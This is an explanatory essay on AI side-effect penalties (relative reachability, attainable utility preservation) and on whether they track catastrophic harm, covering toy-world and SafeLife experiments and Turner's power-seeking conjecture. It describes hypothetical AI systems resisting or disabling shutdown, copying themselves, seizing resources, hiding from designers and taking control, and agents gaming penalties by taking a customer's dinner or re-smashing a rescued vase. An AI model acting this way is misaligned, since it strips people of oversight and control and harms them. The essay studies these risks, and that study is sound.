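# Do reachability and side-effect scores track catastrophic harm?

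## The worry about AI catastrophe and the scores for side effects

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world. Researchers developed several such penalties in the second half of the 2010s, hoping to keep AI systems from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. The penalties were aimed at side effects, which are changes to the world that the task does not require and the designer does not want. The standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase in its way.

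The best-known side-effect penalties are based on what the agent can still reor achieve after it acts, and the agent loses reward when that changes. They don't need a list of things to protect, such as vases. These penalties are value-blind, meaning that they use no information about what people want. That is much of their appeal, since designers find it hard to write down everything people want.

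The vase stands in for much larger harms, though. Some researchers fear that AI could cause catastrophic harm, on the scale of humanity losing control over its future or losing most of what people have built. It is far from obvious that a score designed around the vase tracks harm of that kind. Judging whether it does requires understanding both the worry, which came first, and the formulas.

### An optimizer with almost any goal

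In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Steve Omohundro (2009) used a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so if it ranks its actions by how much chess they lead to, any action that lets a person switch it off ranks near the bottom. Plans that gather more space, time, matter and energy rank near the top, even if they hurt people, because these resources help with almost every goal, including chess. Omohundro expected such a machine to resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. On his account, a fixed goal and enough skill at planning would lead to this behavior without any built-in malice.

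In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in existence is one such aim for any agent whose goal lies in the future, even if the agent doesn't value survival for its own sake. Acquiring resources is another.

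Giving an AI a modest goal doesn't obviously reduce the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom imagined an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep recounting them to become slightly more certain of the number, so it has a use for more resources as long as no other action scores better. He concluded that an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. He added in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. In this scenario, people lose control of the world as a side effect of the agent's pursuit of its goal.

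In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. *Scientific American* published a related argument about a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

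Both claims have been questioned. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, questions whether Russell's "often" is obviously right. Maximising one variable probably does push others to unusual values, but this might not be true of a system that only has to bring its variables to plausible levels. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the convergence thesis on an agent with randomly selected desires. He does not think such an agent is more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival or add to its resources. His results for one-off choices probably bear less on the thesis than they seem to, because the point of gathering resources is to be better placed for later choices.

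### What the vase kept and what it dropped

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, turned part of this worry into a problem that machine-learning labs could work on. Its example was a fictional robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can subtract points for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every disruption in advance. The paper suggested that the designer should have specified something closer to "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible."

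This is recognisably the mechanism Russell described. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an optimizer may cause major disruption to them for a tiny advantage on the task. The problem also remains general across tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning.

Amodei and colleagues also gave a reason to think that a remedy might work without information about what people value. They argued that side effects should be bad on average, because they push the world away from a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. Russell makes the same argument in slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), where he says that non-interference is usually good because the world is roughly the result of people acting on what they want. A robot unsure of the value of the other things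 in the room doesn't need to work it out if it leaves them as they are.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* leaves out other parts of the worry on purpose. It says that one need not invoke "extreme scenarios" about superintelligence to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can lead to speculation that lacks precision. Olah's (2016) announcement on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, describes most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative." It presents the paper's five problems as minor issues today that would matter for future systems. The paper defends its choice on the grounds that empirical work on practical problems is likely to be "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks." Its conclusion treats small accidents as a very concrete threat and concedes that the risk of larger ones is harder to gauge.

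The example of the robot with the box was a sensible way to start a research programme, but it involves a different kind of harm. Omohundro's robot does damage because it acquires more machines and energy, and nobody can stop it. The robot with the box saves a second or two and leaves the room slightly worse off, but people in the office can still switch it off. The discussion of side effects mentions shutdown only in passing, as "an interesting problem in its own right."

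*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggests penalising an agent's influence, which is closer to the old worry about catastrophe. A cleaning robot should perhaps keep its water bucket out of the server room, even if it has no plan to mop there, because it could easily do damage. The paper considers *empowerment*, a measure of how much information the agent's possible actions carry about the state that follows, and explains why simply penalising it would fail. A button that cuts power to a million houses would count as only one bit, and an agent might destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

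### A world with one vase

The proposals that followed use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system called the *agent* chooses what to do and learns by trial and error from the *reward*, a number it receives for what it does. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. The *discount* makes later reward count for less. At a discount of 0.9, a point one step away is worth 0.9 now, and a point two steps away is worth 0.81. Designers also give the agent a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing.

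In a simple example, a room has a vase in the middle. The agent is on the near side or the far side, and the vase is whole or broken, which makes four states. The agent can stay put, walk straight across, which breaks the vase, or walk around it. Nobody can mend a broken vase. Reaching the far side earns 1 point, and walking around subtracts 0.1 for the extra effort. Without a penalty for side effects, the agent walks straight across, because that scores 1 instead of 0.9.

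Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the reachability of one state from another. Let N be the number of steps that a policy takes to get from state x to state y. Then

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γ^N

where γ is a discount used only for this purpose. If γ is 1, the number of steps stops mattering and R is the probability of ever arriving under the best policy. In a room with no element of chance that is either 1 or 0.

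The simplest score is the *unreachability* of the baseline, the reference situation for the comparison:

unreachability = 1 − R(current; baseline)

The baseline is the state that results if the agent does nothing, with the agent on the near side and the vase whole. If the agent walks straight across, no policy leads back to that state, so R is 0 and the score is 1. If it takes the detour, it can walk back, so without discounting R is 1 and the score is 0. If γ is 0.9 and the walk back takes one step, R is 0.9 and the detour scores 0.1. The discounted version therefore slightly penalizes even changes the agent can undo.

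*Relative reachability* (RR) looks at every state in the world, and averages the losses:

RR = the mean over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

With γ at 1, the agent can reach all four states from the baseline. From the far side with the vase broken, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase. The loss is 1 for each of the two states with a whole vase and 0 for the others, so RR is 2/4, or 0.5. The detour scores 0. The "max" makes this a decrease-only penalty, so a state that becomes easier to reach neither raises the score nor offsets a loss. The designer multiplies the score by a weight β and subtracts the result from the reward. In this room, any β above 0.2 makes the agent go around the vase.

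Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), needs a set of auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to compute the penalty and which the designer can draw at random. For each of them, Q(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and afterwards did as well as possible by that reward function. The penalty compares each action with the no-op:

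penalty(s, a) = the sum over auxiliary rewards of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|

The agent maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale. Dividing by the scale, usually the sum of all the Q(s, no-op), corrects for the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. In the paper's loose interpretation, the weight λ expresses how much the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

The room example needs only two auxiliary rewards. One gives a point for every step at which the vase is intact, and the other gives a point for every step the agent spends on the far side. With a discount of 0.9, a point at every step forever is worth 10. Under the vase reward, staying put and taking the detour are each worth 10, while walking straight through is worth 1, because the vase is intact only for the present step. Under the far-side reward, staying put for a step is worth 8.1, and crossing now by either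 path is worth 9. The penalty is therefore 9 + 0.9 = 9.9 for walking straight through and 0.9 for the detour, and the scale is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, the straight walk nets about 0.63 points and the detour about 0.87, so the agent takes the detour.

The detour gets a small penalty because crossing now leaves the agent *better* placed to collect the far-side reward, and AUP is an absolute penalty, which counts gained options as well as lost ones. Turner and colleagues counted gains with shutdown in mind. If someone would switch the agent off when it does nothing, an agent that hides keeps all its auxiliary rewards attainable, and a decrease-only penalty would not penalize hiding. AUP and RR are otherwise similar. With an auxiliary set of one reward function per state, each rewarding only arrival in that state, AUP's deviation measure becomes very similar to RR.

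### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline hardly matters in the room, because nothing moves except the agent. It matters when the environment also changes on its own. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review of the field, treats the baseline as a separate design choice, alongside the measure of deviation and the weight of the penalty.

The obvious baseline is the starting state. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that an agent that loses reward for any distance from the starting state will resist every source of change, including other people. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test of this, set in a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt, one square for each action of the agent, towards a hungry customer who eats it at the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as fast whether or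 not it takes the dish off the belt on the way. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. Under RR or attainable utility with the starting state as baseline, the agent took the dish away, which the researchers call *interference*. An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone, so here the safety measure caused the bad behaviour.

The unreachability score caused no interference on the same belt, but only because the penalty was constant. The agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the score stays at its maximum of 1 and does not affect the agent's decisions.

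The *inaction* baseline compares the world with how it would have gone had the agent never acted. The customer eats in that case too, so the agent has nothing to gain by stopping him. In another example, the belt carries a vase that will smash when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase would have smashed had the agent never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After receiving its reward, the agent is penalized at every step until it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it smash. This weakness is called *offsetting*. It appeared with discounted RR and with every score that counted gains as well as losses. The undiscounted, decrease-only version of RR avoided it, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

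Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the current state with the state the agent would be in if it had skipped only its last action, so the agent is penalized for each action once, when it acts. For example, rescuing a vase incurs a penalty at the time of the rescue and none afterwards. The AUP formula above uses this baseline, since it compares each action with the no-op.

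The repair has its own problems. If the agent *places* a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Both groups therefore simulate doing nothing for some steps after the action and compare the result with doing nothing for the same period without the action. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

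Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline assumes a reason why the reference situation is worth respecting. The starting state suits a world that somebody has already arranged well. Inaction suits a world that will turn out well through its own processes if the agent doesn't interfere. Stepwise inaction suits a world in which people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

### One vase or a hundred

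The unreachability score has another defect that changing the baseline does not fix. Once the agent has done one thing it cannot undo, the baseline is unreachable and the score is 1, its maximum. An agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without further penalty, and if the task requires one irreversible change, the agent has no reason to prefer a mild one. Krakovna and colleagues call this *magnitude insensitivity*.

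They tested for it with a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of toy grid worlds. The agent has to push a box out of its way. The short path pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it sideways, and the agent can still move it later. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gave both pushes the maximum score, and the agent took the short path under every baseline. Relative reachability gave the pushes different scores, because a box in a corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else. Attainable utility also gave them different scores.

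How well RR repairs the defect depends on what "sensitive to magnitude" should mean. If we ignore the agent's position, a room with n vases has 2^n possible states, and each vase that breaks halves the number still within reach. With k vases broken and γ = 1, RR = 1 − 1/2^k, so one broken vase scores 0.5, two score 0.75 and ten score 0.999. Unlike unreachability, RR always gives more damage a higher score. But the first broken vase adds about as much to the score as the next ninety-nine together, and few owners of a hundred vases would weigh the losses that way. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states far more than to others. That might fix the problem, but the score would no longer be value-blind.

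### What it means for a score to track catastrophe

A score tracks catastrophic harm only if plans that end in catastrophe score high relative to the reward at stake. The agent subtracts a weighted score from its reward and chooses the plan with the highest result. Krakovna and colleagues rely on this for an agent that makes omelettes, where a large reward should outweigh the loss of some eggs. But RR can never exceed 1, so the penalty at any one step can never exceed its weight, β. A large enough reward will therefore outweigh the penalty for a catastrophe, just as it outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs.

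Acceptable plans must also score low. On the sushi belt, the unreachability score gave everything its maximum, so it would have given a catastrophe the maximum too, but it was still useless. A designer with such a penalty can either lower its weight until it no longer matters or accept an agent that does the task badly or not at all.

An agent that works to keep its score low must also not cause the harm by another route. This requires more than a good correlation between score and harm across the plans that people happen to think of. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the difference with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once somebody optimizes for it. In their example, a cleaning robot's success normally rises with the amount of bleach it uses, so a designer rewards it for using bleach, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. Penalties can fail in the same way.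 The agent in the restaurant kept its score down by taking away a customer's dinner, and the agent at the other belt did it by smashing the vase it had just saved. A designer could have scored many ordinary plans beforehand and found the ranking sensible without foreseeing either outcome.

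## The case that keeping options open protects unknown goals

Turner and colleagues assume that designers will get the reward function wrong at first, and they treat its design as a repeated game. In each round, the designers write a reward function, and the agent works out and follows the best policy for it. The designers then see what happens and write a better function for the next round. Turner and colleagues judge the agent by the *correct* reward function over the whole game, including the rounds before anybody has written that function down. The agent's shortfall by that measure is called *regret*.

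Designers can usually correct a faulty reward function by changing it, unless the agent has already made the correct goal unachievable. Suppose a faulty reward sends a factory robot to the wrong place. Once the designers fix the reward, the robot goes to the right place. But if the robot smashes an expensive machine on the way, fixing the reward won't bring the machine back.

The designers can't tell the agent to protect the correct goal, because they don't yet know what it is. But big mistakes tend to make many goals harder to achieve at once. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a wrecked machine with every goal that requires the widgets it makes. So an agent that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one, even if those goals were chosen at random and don't include it.

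### Goals that rise and fall together

The argument works only if attainable utilities are correlated across reward functions, so that an action which lowers the agent's prospects for one goal usually lowers them for many others. As everyday examples, Turner and colleagues note that time spent reading a paper is time lost for woodworking, and that a person out on a hike can't get to the airport quickly. They add that if attainable utilities were uncorrelated, a designer would expect to draw an enormous number of random reward functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", but five were enough in their experiments.

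The room with one vase helps explain why so few random reward functions can suffice. It has four states, and the vase is intact in two of them. Suppose each state gets a random reward, and the discount factor is so close to 1 that only the best reachable state matters. In half of all draws, the best state has an intact vase, so breaking the vase lowers the attainable utility, which otherwise stays the same. With five independent draws, the chance that it stays the same in all of them is 1 in 32.

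The assumption is weaker when an irreversible act closes off only a small share of states. By the same arithmetic, if the act closes off one state in a hundred, the chance that none of five random rewards detects the loss is about 95%, and with thirty rewards it is still about 74%. Random goals are good at detecting the loss of a large share of states, but the correct goal may depend on a small share that people care about very much. The agent's ability to achieve the correct goal may then fall without a similar fall for the random goals.

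A penalty on lost options also largely misses reversible harm. If a robot locks a worker in a storeroom for a day and then opens the door, nearly every later option remains, so the penalty is small. The day would still count as a loss under the correct reward function and in the regret of the repeated game.

An agent that hides from its designers remains able to pursue the correct goal, but the designers can no longer give it that goal. This is why AUP penalizes gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses.

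### When the true goal arrives late

The 2019 paper stated the repeated game in words. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, turned it into mathematics. An agent begins without knowing its true goal, but has a probability distribution over the goals it might turn out to have. At each step there is a chance p that a human reveals the true one, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible. Until then, Turner proved, the agent does best by maximizing

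R′(s) = (1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average attainable utility from s)

where both averages run over the possible goals, and the agent discounts the future by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. The second term is the case for keeping options open. An agent that may receive a new goal at any moment should be somewhere from which it can do well by most of them.

An equivalent version looks more like an impact penalty. It takes the average reward and subtracts the attainable utility that the agent has lost compared with doing nothing, multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds of learning the true goal at the next step. The penalty is therefore lighter when correction is expected later. Its weight is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. Turner draws the opposite conclusion, that late correction calls for heavier penalties. But a lighter penalty fits another of his results, that an agent which expects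 correction only in the infinitely distant future can't do better than maximize average reward.

Two features of the mathematics limit what it can support. The agent's actions can't affect when the human reveals the goal, so the model doesn't cover an agent that prevents its own correction. The formula also rewards the agent for gaining options, whereas AUP penalizes gains. Turner warns that an agent maximizing its own power may stop people from correcting it, and he says he has not derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game.

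Victoria Krakovna made a similar argument in an interview with AXRP, an AI safety podcast. She said that side effects matter because people will want to do other things in the same place later. Someone may need a vase for flowers at a dinner party, for example, but breaking it wouldn't matter if nobody were going to use the room again.

Her version rewards the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that a reference agent, which does nothing in the meantime, could also complete. If a customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, no future task involving the sushi counts, so the agent has no reason to take it away. In worlds without chance, this is equivalent to relative reachability. Krakovna found it reassuring that a derivation from first principles produced a measure that had seemed somewhat ad hoc. She had no satisfactory version for worlds with chance, such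 as one where a customer might or might not walk in.

### Tests in three small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines with three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) in the Sushi, Vase and Box worlds. They also varied the discounting and whether the penalty counted only losses or all changes. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because it had convergence problems.

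The agents were *tabular*: they stored a separate value for each action in each state, which is possible only in a tiny world. Each trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is the undesired one.

| World | Score with no penalty | Penalties that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | RR and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline |
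| Vase | 0.98 | With the inaction baseline: all absolute penalties, discounted unreachability and discounted RR |
| Box | 0 | Unreachability with every baseline |

With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds. Undiscounted, decrease-only relative reachability also did well in all three with the plain inaction baseline.

Only Box shows a penalty improving on an agent without one. In Sushi and Vase, the agent without a penalty already behaved well most of the time, so those worlds test whether a penalty introduces bad behavior and aren't evidence that it protects anything.

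The researchers also chose the penalty weights using information a designer wouldn't have. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. This is a fair test of whether any weight works, but it doesn't show that someone without access to the true preferences would find that weight.

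Krakovna has since changed her mind about the Vase test. She told AXRP that the problem was partly the task reward, which the agent got for taking the vase off the belt, not for keeping it intact. In her first version, the agent repeatedly put the vase back on the belt and took it off. She fixed this by rearranging the environment so that the agent couldn't catch up with the vase again.

She has also become less keen on the stepwise baseline, which the test had favored. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline treats an open door as normal, so the agent loses reward for closing it, even though this kind of offsetting is desirable. She now leans towards something like the plain inaction baseline, with a better task reward to stop the agent from smashing the vase, though without a complete answer for how to separate good offsetting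 from bad.

### Random goals in grid worlds

The tests by Turner and colleagues rely more on the idea of random goals. Their Options test is the box puzzle with a crate instead of a box, and Offset is the vase on the belt. In Damage, the agent can bump into a pacing human, who then disappears, and in Interference, it can block a pallet on its way to a human. The agent received 1 point for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 points from its performance score, a penalty the agent did not observe.

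Each auxiliary reward function gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The default was 30 such functions, and the learning curves average 50 trials. An agent without a penalty failed Options and Damage but passed Interference and Offset. AUP passed all four, but it failed Interference when the baseline was the starting state and Offset when it was the inaction baseline. Relative reachability also failed Offset. A version of AUP that penalized only losses passed all four tests too, so the reason to penalize gains comes from a fifth test, which involves an off-switch.

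Turner and colleagues attributed AUP's better results to its baseline and to its counting of gains, and expected that relative reachability would pass too if it had both. In their view, AUP's main added benefit is that it should be easier to scale, since relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

The penalty weight λ was easy to interpret here. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1. The agent nets 1 − λ for completing the task, so it never completes it when λ is above 1. A designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful, without knowing which side effects to look for. In Options, the agent causes the side effect again when λ is very low.

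### Changing the goal after ten steps

Unlike those tests, one in Turner's thesis corrects the agent's goal partway through. It again uses Options and Damage. The agent follows its policy for ten steps, then learns the true goal and pursues it optimally. Its score is its reward under the true goal from beginning to end. Turner drew 1,000 true goals at random and compared an AUP agent with one trained only on the task reward.

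In Options, the AUP agent scored higher on 780 of the 1,000 goals. In Damage it scored higher on 493, with a median difference of −0.03. Its average was slightly better there because of a few large wins, but sparing the human made almost no difference for a typical random goal. Turner writes that he is unsure why the two worlds differ.

One possible reason is that a pacing human keeps changing the state, so an agent whose random goal rewards one particular state can't stay in it unless the human is removed. If that is right, the correlation assumption fails in a case where the harm is to a person. The penalty still led the AUP agent to avoid the human in Damage, as desired. But the proposed justification, that sparing the human preserves the agent's ability to serve an unknown goal, held for only about half of the goals.

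The argument is strongest in a comparison of two opposite goals. When the true goal was to reach the target without the side effect, the AUP agent led by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. Turner then reversed the goal, so that the designers wanted the crate in the corner or the human gone, and the AUP agent trailed by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage. An agent can't get the crate out once it has wedged it in the corner, but an agent that has left the crate alone can still push it there later and loses only a little time.

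### SafeLife

These results come from a world with a few dozen states and may not hold in a larger one. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP in SafeLife, a test suite with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have, and small disturbances can spread far. The agent moves through this grid, creating and destroying cells.

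The agent earns reward for making gray cells in marked areas in the three "append" tasks, and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. The levels also contain green patterns, which the task reward ignores. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds about 4 points.

Fully random rewards would have been too hard to learn in a world this size, so the researchers let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to attain it, then trained on the task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps.

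They compared AUP with PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms with no side-effect penalty, and with a crude penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state. They also tested a version of AUP that took its auxiliary reward from a random projection of the screen. For each task, they generated four sets of eight levels and ran five seeds on each set, testing the agents on the levels they had trained on. They tuned the settings only on the easiest append task.

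| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward | Crude penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Above PPO | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Equal to PPO | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | Below PPO | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn (new cells appear at random) | 39% | 111% of PPO | Usually no reward at all |

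The most impressive result is on append-spawn, where the world changes by itself. There, the agent penalized for every change wandered, while AUP did the task better than PPO and disturbed fewer than half as many green cells. On two of the tasks where less changes by itself, penalizing every change protected the green cells better than AUP did, but reduced reward more.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. In a separate run on append-still-easy, with three sets of levels, AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 27.8%. The paper says the random-projection version did "extremely poorly" on append-spawn, but a few lines later it says this version matched AUP's reward there and cut PPO's side effects by 48%.

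Performance was also sensitive to the settings. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at a weight of 5 the agent stopped moving. When every episode used a new level, the default version removed only about a fifth of the side effects and lost about a fifth of the reward, although a larger encoding kept the reward up.

Using more auxiliary rewards reduced side effects in the grid worlds but not in SafeLife. There, going from one to four raised the side-effect score from 2.19 to 3.77, close to PPO's 4.25, and cut the reward to 9.6. With eight, the agent received almost no reward.

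Turner and colleagues had suggested that one auxiliary reward was enough because attainable utilities are heavily correlated. If so, four should work about as well as one, since the penalty averages over them. But the paper's description suggests that all the auxiliary rewards in this comparison came from one number. They would then be copies or multiples of one goal, and the collapse would be stronger evidence about training several networks than about the correlation of goals. The SafeLife experiments would also never have included a varied set of goals under the default encoding. The researchers also suggested that the penalty might be helping the agent learn the task, since AUP learned it faster than PPO once the penalty began.

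The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper and published the reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer called the work ground-breaking but considered it only a proof of concept, with too few comparisons and none with a reachability penalty. Another asked what a given percentage of PPO's side effects would mean in a more realistic environment, and noted that several of the main results overlapped heavily. A third pointed out that real settings may have no obvious "do nothing" action, and that a long period of random behavior may be impractical. For example, a robot learning among breakable equipment could damage it if it began with 100,000 random movements.

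The first reviewer asked whether an agent trained for longer might "overfit" the single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects. This question bears more directly on whether such a score can hold up under optimization. The agent only has to preserve its ability to attain that one reward, and with enough training it could perhaps learn which green patterns don't affect it. The published experiments stop at five or six million steps.

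### What a penalty is supposed to do

The researchers claimed less for their penalties than the argument might suggest. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that they did not have a complete solution, because there could be bad incentives they had not considered. They regarded avoiding the known ones as "a bare minimum" for an agent that is both safe and useful. The SafeLife paper warns that developers "should not blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty". It adds that AUP shapes only the agent's final policy, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training.

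How much this modesty matters depends on what the penalty is used for. It could serve as a *regularizer*, restraining an AI whose goal is roughly right but may contain mistakes. The AI would start with laundry and dishes, then take on more consequential work as evidence about people's wishes accumulated and the designers relaxed the penalty. The repeated game models this use, with the penalty limiting the damage while the designers keep correcting the goal.

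A penalty might instead apply only during training and testing, when an AI's goals could still be badly wrong. Or it could permanently limit the influence of an AI built for a narrow purpose, such as answering questions without making large changes to the world. Some people also value the research for clarifying what "impact" means, even if no one ever uses a penalty.

Krakovna also considers larger harms. She described side-effect research to AXRP as a minimal form of value alignment, which might at least stop an AI from turning the Earth into paperclips even if it doesn't do exactly what people want. A penalty has to do more here than in the repeated game, because a regularizer can miss some damage as long as the next correction arrives, whereas a permanent limit on influence has to work even if the goal stays wrong.

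## The case that an AI should be penalised for gaining power

In 2020 Turner gave a different reason for penalizing changes in attainable utility, one directly about catastrophe. He proposed that an AI with a bad goal would do catastrophic harm mainly while gaining power for itself. If designers could remove its reasons for gaining power, it would have little reason to cause a catastrophe, even if its goal stayed wrong and nobody had told it what people want.

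### A disaster from almost anyone's point of view

According to Turner, an event has an impact on a person when it changes how well that person can get what they want, and a catastrophe destroys that ability. Some catastrophes are bad only for those with an unusual goal. A creature that cares only about its pebbles loses everything if they turn into obsidian, but nobody else minds. An asteroid strike is bad for nearly everyone, because it stops people from living good lives, trout from surviving in rivers, and a machine whose goal is to build red cubes from building them. Turner calls such an event an *objective catastrophe* because it destroys the ability of many agents to get what they want.

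He thinks most catastrophes for humanity are objective. Human values are complicated, and a written version of them could easily leave out something essential. But people's ability to get what they want is less fragile, because with energy, materials, time and competence they can build a good future in many ways, and a disaster in one place doesn't usually spoil what they do elsewhere.

He considers a counterexample, an event that traumatizes all of humanity but leaves trout and machines unharmed. He answers that traumatized people would also be worse at building red cubes and at staying alive, so they would have lost power in general. This is true, but it changes the test a little, because only one species has become less able to achieve many goals. Other agents can do as much as before, so an AI that checked only its own abilities would not detect the loss.

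The argument then turns to AI. Suppose you have built a settlement, and somebody drives you out, fortifies it and hires guards. The land could still give you what you want, and its new owner could let you have it, but probably won't. According to Turner's *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, unaligned goals tend to make catastrophic plans optimal, and the reason is that power serves those goals. He derives it from two claims:

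1. As long as people keep control over the future, their long-run prospects remain reasonably good.
2. Realistically, an agent has an incentive to take that control away only in order to gain power for its own goal.

Turner allowed for exceptions. An AI could set off a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid, without seeking power. An AI with a malicious goal could seek harm for its own sake. Some unaligned goals are harmless, such as one best achieved by doing nothing. Turner also considered only a single capable AI acting on the world, leaving out *structural risk*, the wider consequences of many people deploying such systems.

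He was 70% confident in the conjecture and, if it is true, 85% confident that a penalty that really captured the idea would prevent catastrophe. The chance of both is therefore about 60%, assuming a formula can capture the idea.

### What "tends to" leaves open

Turner derived a safeguard from the conjecture by reversing it. He reasoned that if catastrophes come from seeking power, an agent that doesn't seek power won't cause one. He described this as the outline of an argument, not an absolute rule. The reversal would be valid if *every* catastrophe came from seeking power, but the conjecture is only that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe through power-seeking.

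Suppose that 100 unaligned goals each make some catastrophic plan optimal, and that 95 of them do so because the plan brings power. Removing the incentive to gain power does nothing about the other five, and it may not prevent catastrophe for all of the 95. Agents with those 95 goals will now look for the best plan that keeps their penalty low, and for some of them that plan, which used to be second best, might also be catastrophic. The conjecture covers only what agents do without a penalty.

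Turner suggested that power-seeking might be the main way a sufficiently intelligent system has a large effect on the world. Krakovna agreed that it was important to address, but she wasn't sure it would be the main way, because she doubted the conjecture. She argued that a very capable AI could fairly easily trigger a pandemic, accidental nuclear war or extreme climate change without taking over the world. She gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and could kill most life on the planet by carelessly letting one escape. A penalty on gaining power wouldn't discourage this, because the pandemic wouldn't help the AI design more viruses, but it would penalise the AI for reading a biology textbook, which would make it better at its job.

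The virus example doesn't refute Turner, because his claim was about incentives and he had already listed accidents as an exception. Removing the incentive to cause a catastrophe still helps when accidents remain possible, since a careless AI isn't searching for a way around the laboratory's other precautions. But the example does show that an accident can do as much harm as a catastrophe the AI has an incentive to cause.

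### What the power theorems prove

Turner's second claim builds on the old idea that power helps with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave that idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state as the agent's average attainable utility from it, over many reward functions, after removing the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect:

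POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the attainable utility from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as the discount γ approaches 1.

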